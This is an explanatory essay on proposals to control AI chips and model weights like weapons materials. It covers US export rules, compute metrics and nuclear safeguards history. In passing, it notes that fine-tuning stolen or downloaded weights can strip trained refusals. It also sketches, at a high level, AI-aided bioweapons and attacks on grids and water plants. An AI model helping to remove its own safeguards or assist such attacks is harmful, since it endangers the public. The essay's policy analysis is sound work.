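# Controlling AI chips and model weights like the materials for weapons of mass destruction

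## AI chips, model weights and the control of weapons materials

For more than half a century, governments have restricted trade in the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some strategists now propose similar controls on the chips that train and run large AI models and on the files that hold the finished models. The aim is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups by restricting what they need to build it. The fullest statement of the proposal is "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

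The proposal concerns rogue actors, the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. But the United States wrote most existing law on AI chips mainly with China, a rival great power, in mind. It is an open question how far that law can also work against rogue actors.

### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. An ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that all work at once. This design suits drawing images, because a computer can calculate most pixels separately. It also suits neural networks, because their computation is almost entirely multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. GPUs are now used for graphics, supercomputing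 and AI, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that researchers began training neural networks on GPUs around 2010–2012, which allowed the networks to grow much larger.

Two Nvidia chips come up often in the policy debate, the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts both at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They use the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Nvidia has since released a faster generation, Blackwell, but the H100 and H200 remained in wide use for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

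Developers train frontier models on many chips at once. Operators typically mount eight chips in each server and connect the servers in a data centre. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts. In June 2025, the AI company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips at its Colossus site, by IFP's count.

Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a model. An H100 has a top speed of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, the total is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 10,000 × 7.8 million × 0.4, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

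Training, the process that produces a model, begins with a network of more or less random numbers. The computer feeds in text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples and on human feedback, to make it useful and teach it to refuse some requests. Sastry and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of development.

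Running a model, called inference, uses its trained weights without changing them. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a company with millions of users runs many copies at once, so its total compute use can be very large. Training and inference also strain different parts of the chip, which matters for how the law measures chips. According to IFP, arithmetic speed usually limits training, while the speed at which memory can deliver data to the processor usually limits inference.

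### Weights and the ways to reach a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In practice, a finished model is a file of weights and a comparatively short program that sets the order of the arithmetic. Meta's Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion weights. At one byte (8 bits) each, they take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Frontier models are also stored as files, though larger ones.

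Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. A small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, changes how the model behaves and can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than the original training.

Most people use a hosted model, so they never have a copy of the weights. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can screen requests, keep records, ask for identification and close accounts.

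The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. The developer also cannot recall the weights once others have copies.

The remaining route is theft, in which an intruder or a dishonest employee copies the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep hosted. The thief can then do everything a downloader can, possibly with a more capable model. The owner may not notice, because the original weights stay in place.

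Someone who steals or downloads model weights still needs chips to run them, but does not have to own the chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as using computing power from chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, so the customer receives no hardware.

Many proposals for controlling AI start with the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily and one person's use does not use them up. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and officials can count them and add up their computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in chip manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues concede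 that some specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little compute, and that controlling chips would be less effective against those.

### What a weapons input is

A weapons input is a material or item that is essential for making a given weapon of mass destruction. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers generally want around 90%. Raising the share takes an industrial plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges that spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier. Even with a workable design, a group can't build a bomb unless it has such a plant or a supplier of the material.

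Four institutions do much of the international work of control:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits recognised nuclear-weapon status to five states and binds its other members not to acquire such weapons.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency, in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of exporting governments that agree on common conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment.
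- The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, coordinates its members' export rules on chemical precursors, biological agents and the equipment for making weapons from them.

Precursors are chemicals used to make poisons such as mustard gas or nerve agents, and many also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas but also an ingredient in some inks and dyes, so governments could not ban it without harming honest buyers. Instead, they license its export and ask who the buyer is and what the chemical is for.

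AI chips resemble thiodiglycol, a chemical with many civilian uses, more than weapons-grade uranium, which has few civilian uses and moves in small, closely guarded quantities. IFP estimated that customers had installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and a close variant worldwide by the end of 2025, nearly all of them for commercial work. Model weights fit the comparison with weapons materials less well, because an inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a file removes nothing.

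### How an export control works

An export control is a rule against sending an item abroad, or transferring it to a foreign person, without a government licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group have no customs officers and depend on their members' national export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civil and military uses. In guidance to industry, BIS (2024) says that whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user.

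A company that wants to sell H100s abroad first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. It also checks the destination against BIS's country groups. One of these, Country Group D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The company then checks the buyer against public lists of restricted firms and people. If the rules require a licence and no exception applies, it applies for one and waits for a decision.

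How officials decide on a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Case-by-case review has no stated leaning. A trade that requires a licence can therefore flow freely or almost stop, depending on the policy. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), for instance, extended the chip rules to dozens of further countries, but set a general presumption of approval for those outside Country Group D:5 and Macau.

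US export controls can also cover goods that never enter the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100, and a server maker may ship it from one Asian country to another. Under the foreign direct product rules, the chip can still be subject to US controls if its manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment.

An export can also happen inside the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the term in the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export". Technology here means information, such as the design of a chip, and a conversation or a look at the drawings can be enough to release it. BIS counts the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A California chip designer may therefore need a licence before an engineer on a work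 visa can see certain files. The requirement does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster with an "is informed" letter. BIS can notify one company by letter that it now needs a licence to send particular items to particular buyers or countries. The letter also sets out the policy for reviewing licence applications, and it binds only the company that receives it. BIS treats a breach like any other export violation, with administrative or criminal penalties.

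Remote access sat awkwardly in this system, because the customer who rents a chip receives no item. BIS's earlier advice, which WilmerHale quotes, was that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. BIS changed course in November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on data centres that serve companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. (The rule's text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of the Trump administration.)

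In January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule that created it, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### Total processing performance

To control chips by their power, a regulator needs a number. The US measure since October 2023 is total processing performance, or TPP:

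TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

For the H100, that gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia often lists 3,958 for the same chip in its specification tables. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and using it here would wrongly double the result.

The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when each number is half as long. Without this correction, a designer could raise or lower a chip's score by choosing a different number format. In the 2023 rule, BIS put its strictest controls on data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips.

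Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give a company from the restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

IFP warns that the measure can mislead when the chips being compared come from different generations. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second, only two and a half times as many as the H100. In late 2025, developers were not yet known to use the 4-bit speed to train frontier models.

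TPP also leaves out memory, so it is a better measure of a chip's value for training models than for running them. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, to fit under the American thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, yet IFP rates it as highly competitive for its price on some inference work. A rogue actor with a downloaded or stolen model would mostly be doing inference, and on a far smaller scale than the rules are designed for. Llama 2 70B, for example, fits on a single H100 with little memory to spare.

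## The argument and its premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a national security policy based on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The nonproliferation part argues for guarding chips and weights like weapons materials. It has the fairly narrow aim of keeping rogue actors from getting AI that could help them cause a catastrophe.

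The other two parts, competitiveness and deterrence, are about great powers. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces through AI. Deterrence means that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and this prospect should discourage anyone from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the sabotage as cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

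### Rogue actors and great powers

A threat of retaliation works on a government that has cities, an economy and its own hold on power to lose, but it does little against a group that welcomes mass death or expects to die in its own attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit the capabilities of rogue actors. They try to influence the intentions of great powers instead, because the United States and China already have chips, engineers and models, and neither can take these away from the other.

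Arguments about chip exports often confuse the strategy's aim of keeping AI chips from terrorists with the aim of slowing China. Controls could achieve either aim without doing much for the other. The number of banned chips that reach Chinese companies is mostly evidence of how well the United States restrains a rival. It is only indirect evidence of whether terrorists could get chips, because it reflects how easily chips leak out of legal trade.

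The category of rogue actor includes both a cult with a few dozen technically trained members and North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, state hackers and a government that wants to survive. Deterrence works to some extent on North Korea but hardly at all on the cult. North Korea is also much better at stealing files and evading trade restrictions, so a safeguard that stops the cult may not stop North Korea. The proposal is easier to assess against one of these adversaries at a time.

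### The six premises

The argument for controls depends on six claims. Hendrycks and colleagues make them partly in a discussion of terrorism and partly in their nonproliferation chapter, and do not set them out as a numbered list:

1. AI will let small groups build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
2. In both of those fields, attack beats defence.
3. Compute determines what an AI system can do.
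4. AI chips are physical goods and only a few firms make them, so governments can track them.
5. Nobody can recall model weights after someone has published them.
6. Rival great powers share an interest in denying these capabilities to rogue actors.

**Small groups (premise 1).** Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Aum had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. If they failed for lack of expertise, an AI system with the knowledge of a good virologist could have supplied it by suggesting a pathogen, explaining where to get materials and working out why an experiment went wrong. Unlike sarin, a contagious biological agent copies itself, so a small release could grow into a pandemic.

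Much depends on what had been holding such groups back. Published papers already contain a good deal of virology, but laboratory work also takes skill, equipment and patience. An AI model might remove one obstacle and leave the others. Or it might also guide a novice through the practical steps, in which case the number of people able to attempt an attack would rise sharply. Experiments can test this, at least for the harmless stages of the work.

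Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks on infrastructure that require no one on site. A hacker could take over large numbers of internet-connected thermostats and switch them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. At a water treatment plant, an intruder could falsify sensor readings so that operators miss a dangerous mixture. Until now, such attacks have mostly required the skills of a state's hacking unit. The worry is that a capable AI system would give those skills to people without such a unit.

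**Attack and defence (premise 2).** A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as helping attackers exploit them. If defenders benefited more, spreading the capability widely would make everyone safer and controls would do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that biology and infrastructure are unusual because defenders there are slow. After the release of a new pathogen, defenders have to develop and test a vaccine, then manufacture and deliver billions of doses, while the attacker has nothing further to do. Covid-19 vaccines set the record for speed, and the first were authorised about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

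Infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", the delay between finding a software flaw and fixing it. The operator of a power station may be unable to stop the machines to install an update, or may depend on old software from a company that no longer exists. Discovering a flaw sooner does not help much if nobody can fix it for years. The argument is weaker for phones and web browsers, which update themselves within days. Economists and security researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up defence elsewhere.

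**Compute and capability (premise 3).** Developers have found that models trained with more compute are better on average, and that the improvement is fairly predictable. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that compute plays roughly the same role in AI as fissile material does in a bomb, in that no one can build either without the key input, however good their ideas.

A shortage of chips keeps a small group from training a frontier model, but it may not keep the group from using one that somebody else trained. A training run that occupies 10,000 H100s for 90 days would take a group with 100 smuggled H100s almost 25 years. But a single server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. The premise that compute determines capability also assumes that the amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability stays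 high. If better methods cut that amount by a large factor every year, chip controls only delay the group from reaching that capability.

**Tracking chips (premise 4).** Tracking is the practical half of the comparison between AI chips and uranium. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because legitimate buyers purchase millions of AI chips. Governments have to notice when a few thousand, or a few hundred, go missing, which gets harder the fewer chips a rogue actor needs.

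Premise 5, on published weights, is the least disputed of the six. A developer that misjudges a hosted model can correct the mistake on its own servers the same day, but it cannot correct copies that other people have downloaded.

**Shared interest (premise 6).** The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while aiming missiles at each other, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar cooperation on AI. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks said that biological weapons would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. This is presumably because an epidemic does not stop at the border of the country that started it, and a superpower has more precise ways to hurt an enemy.

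The same reasoning is less convincing for cyberattacks. Great powers want to be able to break into each other's power grids, and they keep stocks of unpatched software flaws for that purpose. They might agree that terrorists should not have such tools but refuse any rule that would limit their own. A state may also tolerate a leak if it expects the harm to fall mainly on its rival.

### Compute security

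Hendrycks and colleagues group their measures into three categories, based on how someone could get hold of a dangerous model. Compute security applies to a group that wants to train its own model or needs chips for one it has obtained. Information security guards against theft and includes their proposal on published weights. AI security concerns people who use a model through the developer's own service.

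Compute security means knowing reliably where the high-end AI chips are and keeping them from unauthorised users. The main tool is the export licence, extended to work as a register. A seller would record each chip and its recipient, and the recipient would need new permission to resell it. Ordinary export licensing is weak on resale. Officials may examine the first buyer carefully but hear nothing when that buyer sells the servers to a second company, which sells them to a third.

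A register is useful only if it is accurate, so inspectors would visit data centres and check that the chips in the racks match the records. The owner of a smuggled chip could falsely report that it broke or became obsolete and was scrapped. Verified decommissioning would prevent this by requiring proof that the chip no longer works. Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to report their own location, which would catch some diversions between inspections.

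This resembles the accounting for nuclear material, where inspectors compare a plant's books with what is in its stores. For uranium, the tolerable error is small because a bomb takes only tens of kilograms. The equivalent figure for chips is unclear. Ten missing servers would be trivial if the danger is someone training a frontier model, but they could matter a great deal if the danger is someone running a stolen one.

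### Information security

The second lever protects model weights and research secrets. A rogue actor who stole the weights would avoid the whole cost of training, by far the largest expense. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to defend against both outside hackers and their own staff. An employee with the right access can copy a file that an outsider might spend years trying to reach, and may do it for money, out of conviction or under threat. So they propose vetting people before giving them access to the weights, much as governments vet people who handle classified material.

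Secure storage doesn't stop a developer from giving the weights away, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would not affect most open-weight models, since a model can write software or translate contracts without being able to guide someone through making a virus. A rule based on training compute instead of capability would be easier to apply, but it would miss a small specialised model and catch large harmless ones.

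The ban has to be international because one release anywhere makes a model available to everyone. If American and European companies all held back but a single Chinese, Emirati or Indian laboratory published a virologist-level model, rogue actors could download that one. Chip controls lose less of their effect when one country ignores them. That country adds some chips to the black market, but controls elsewhere still make large clusters hard to assemble.

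Deciding when a model is dangerous enough to control is difficult in practice. Testers can compare its answers with those of working virologists, but a test score is at best a rough guide to whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Testers would also have to measure what the model can do after fine-tuning. They have to do all this before the weights are published, because after that a bad result can serve only as a warning.

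### AI security

The third lever concerns hosted models, which people use through the developer without having the weights themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the screening done by DNA synthesis companies, which check the sequences that laboratories order against those of known pathogens and refuse suspicious orders. An AI company can likewise train its model to refuse certain requests and use separate software to catch any that the model fails to refuse.

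Refusing to help anyone with dangerous biology would obstruct legitimate research on vaccines and infectious disease, so the proposal is to check customers instead. Banks must already establish who their customers are, and an AI company could do the same for the few people who want this kind of help. A researcher at a known institute would get fuller answers than an anonymous account. Records from the checks would help investigators if the researcher later turned out to be lying.

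Companies have to pay for these safeguards and may lose customers because of them, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Governments can correct this through licensing or liability. Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model. Under liability, it can proceed without approval but must pay for any damage that results. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability because it lets the people who understand the system best choose the safeguards, and developers don't have to wait for approval from an official who may understand it less well.

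Liability is known to work less well for very large harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is about the same whether an accident would cost ten times the company's value or a thousand times. After a serious pandemic, it might also be impossible to establish which model the attacker had used. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damages, but insurers would have very little experience to base their prices on. Relying on liability for developers is a little odd in a strategy modelled on weapons controls, since states do not let private companies enrich uranium at their own risk. The proposal places severe controls on chips and weights but comparatively light ones on the businesses that produce the models.

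### How much security is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues want information security good enough to stop terrorists. They think "superpower-proof" security, which would keep out a great power's intelligence services, is implausible. Such a service can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and spend years on a single target. A company that seriously tried to resist it would have to isolate its computers and move its researchers to guarded sites. It would also have to turn away many foreign staff, and American AI companies rely on them heavily.

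The lower standard fits the rest of the strategy because deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see roughly what the other is building. A perfectly sealed laboratory would make rivals more nervous. The lower standard also costs less, since companies can guard against terrorists with security like that of a careful bank, without becoming part of the military.

The strategy more or less concedes that Chinese intelligence could copy the weights of an American frontier model. If that happened, rogue actors would have two places to steal them from, the second outside American control, and the weights would be only as safe as the less careful holder kept them. The strategy therefore relies on the shared interest of the great powers (premise 6) as well as on locks and background checks. North Korea is again the hard case, because the strategy defines it as a rogue actor but its hackers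 are a good deal closer to a superpower's in ability.

### Earlier statements and early support

The idea of using chips as a point of control is older than the strategy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the most thorough account of it about a year earlier, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They described how governments could use compute to see who is building large models, steer chips towards some users and uses, and enforce rules. They also compared compute with uranium in an appendix. But terrorism was one concern among many, and they spent a good part of the paper on the dangers of compute policy itself, such as threats to privacy and the concentration of power. Hendrycks and colleagues added a tighter focus on rogue actors and made chip controls part of a general strategy for dealing with rival states.

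Early support came from Varun Krovi, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In a statement published by the Center for AI Safety, he called the recommendations the "boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet" to the security problems that AI raises. Hendrycks founded and directs that centre, so the praise shows that his own organisation meant to lobby for the strategy and is not much of an outside endorsement.

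### What the three authors have said since

Schmidt has become less confident in chip controls, at least as a way of holding back China. He spoke at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank he chairs, and SCSP (2026) posted the recording in May. According to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a transcript of the talk, he said the controls had limited China's access to hardware, but the policy was "largely beginning to not work". He said Chinese engineers had used software to get good results from weaker chips. A year earlier he had put China one to two years behind the United States, and he now thought the gap was at most six months.

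Schmidt made two other remarks in the same talk that bear more directly on rogue actors. He said that building such systems takes a whole country's worth of engineers, scientists, money and hardware, and that perhaps three or four countries or groups of allies would manage it. If so, no terrorist group will train a frontier model. He also complained that China was spreading its models around the world as open source, which left them largely uncontrolled. A group that can download a model a few months behind the frontier has little reason to train one. Together, the remarks support premise 3, that compute limits who can build these systems, but suggest that the limit matters less than it did.

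Wang's opinions seem to have changed less than his job. He left Scale AI to run AI development at Meta, which had made its name in AI by publishing weights, so he had to decide in practice what to release. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Wang said this was because of findings about biological risk during development, according to Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge*. Meta applied something like the proposed ban on virologist-level weights to itself, though no law required it.

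In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open, which Wang called the most capable American open-weight model to date, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that the model had extra safety training and met Meta's own criteria for release. The release is compatible with the ban if the model is less capable than an expert virologist, but outsiders have to rely on Meta's judgement that it is. In TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. He also expected developers in China to use the open model and welcomed this.

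The release of Muse Spark Open shows that people can run a large open-weight model on hardware that a control on data-centre chips would not cover. The model has 816 billion weights, and Mint reports that it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A register of data-centre chips would not record the sale of either computer.

Wang has also written about superintelligence, warning in posts quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* that humans might be unable to control a system that improves itself without limit. Those posts were about what AI companies should build, not chip controls. Hendrycks has continued to defend the deterrence half of the strategy. AI Frontiers, the magazine he edits, lists a reply to critics titled "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" on his author page, *Dan Hendrycks*.

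### Which evidence bears on which premise

The six premises call for quite different kinds of evidence, and the three levers do not all depend on the same ones.

| Premise | Measures that depend on it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI lets small groups cause mass harm | All three levers | Experiments comparing people who work with and without AI help; recorded cases of misuse |
| 2. Attack beats defence | Mainly the ban on virologist-level weights | Time needed to produce vaccines and repair software; results when defenders use the same models |
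| 3. Compute determines capability | Compute security | Measurements of the compute needed to reach a given level of skill, year by year |
| 4. Governments can track chips | Compute security | Smuggling cases, inspection results and the record of export enforcement |
| 5. Published weights are beyond recall | The ban; protection against theft | What happened after past leaks and releases; tests of whether safeguards survive fine-tuning |
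| 6. Great powers share an interest | The ban; chip controls outside the United States and its allies | Past weapons treaties; what states have agreed on AI |

The whole argument depends on the claim about small groups, because if AI gives them little real help, there is no reason to keep it from them. The claims about compute and about tracking chips support only compute security. Even if both were false, a company could still sensibly vet its staff and check its customers. And even a perfect register of chips would not stop a would-be poisoner who has an ordinary account on a hosted model.

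The history of weapons controls is less directly relevant. It can show whether restricting materials has kept weapons from terrorists before, how long such restrictions lasted and why rival states tolerated them. How far those lessons apply to AI depends on how closely chips and weights resemble uranium and nerve-agent precursors in the ways that made the older controls work.

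## What the history of weapons controls shows

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than governments once expected. Four countries had them in 1963, and nine do today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* quotes President Kennedy's 1963 warning of a world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear security, reviews such forecasts in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary gave him a secret study naming eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. Only China and Israel had done so by then. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA identified ten more candidates, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to build weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

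Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit export controls for the rarity of catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction. Robichaud puts more weight on countries' own decisions, since most considered the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it. Suppliers' controls made a weapons programme slower and more expensive. Superpower security guarantees, the threat of sanctions or air strikes, and a growing norm against the bomb made a programme less attractive. Researchers have had trouble separating these causes. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found that they lacked robust knowledge even of how civilian nuclear power relates to acquiring weapons.

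Most of those reasons for restraint don't apply to terrorist groups. Still, no such group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, although al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get one. Aum bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, partly because it hoped to find uranium there, but it couldn't have used the ore without an enrichment plant. The principle of a simple uranium bomb had been public for decades, so what Aum lacked was presumably the enriched uranium. This is probably the best historical evidence for the strategy, but so few groups have tried that their failure proves less than it seems to.

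### The limits of a single case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them acknowledge that they are limited by having only one such history, which nobody can rerun without the controls. The record proves that governments can restrict a valuable technology for decades, but it can't prove how much the restrictions achieved or that they would achieve as much for something else. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can also show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

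The timing of nuclear controls also makes them an awkward model to copy. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that it is too simple to say the horror of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Exporting states tightened their rules after India's test in 1974, and the IAEA sought stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Robichaud finds this somewhat reassuring, since weak rules can be strengthened after a scare. It is less reassuring for model weights, because a rule adopted after weights are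 published comes too late to control them.

### How inspectors count uranium

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a stockroom. Inspectors visit civil plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains. For each part of a plant, the operator keeps a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

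Inspectors take their own measurements, and they seal containers and install cameras so they don't have to remeasure the same stock at every visit. The measured amount rarely matches the records exactly, because scales have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly.

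The IAEA calls the rough amount needed for one bomb a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) says it aims to detect the loss of that much within one month. The work is large but manageable. The IAEA reports that its inspectors made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

Nuclear safeguards depend on what governments declare and whom they let in. The IAEA concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, some of it with undeclared material. Inspectors later visited Iran's declared sites almost daily, but Iran shut them out after Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war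 deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. A chip register would have the same weakness. It would show how many chips a country had before it stopped cooperating, and other governments would then have to decide what to do.

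### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered components from workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, and many of the parts looked like ordinary industrial goods. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

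Robichaud thinks the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. That seems a little generous, given that Iran's first centrifuges followed a design from Khan, but Libya's experience supports him. Libya had bought designs and thousands of parts, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program. The stolen designs saved it years of research, yet it still had to build and run delicate machines. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished product.

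### Securing Soviet material after 1991

Soviet nuclear plants relied more on armed guards and closed towns than on accurate records to prevent theft. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, an engineer named Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the plant where he worked in Podolsk, near Moscow. He took it in amounts small enough to fall within the losses the plant's accounts allowed, and the police caught him by chance.

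The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law in December 1991 to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States helped remove the warheads left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, improve the protection of nuclear stores and destroy chemical weapons. In 1994 American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

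Hendrycks and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for cooperation with China. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium because a leak would endanger both countries, and they think treating chips like fissile material might encourage China to keep track of its chips. The programme shows that a government will pay to secure a former enemy's nuclear material. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money and wanted the help. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it no longer needed American funds. China is in a much stronger position, and American officials would be asking it to guard chips that they have tried to stop it from buying.

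### Aum Shinrikyo's chemicals and germs

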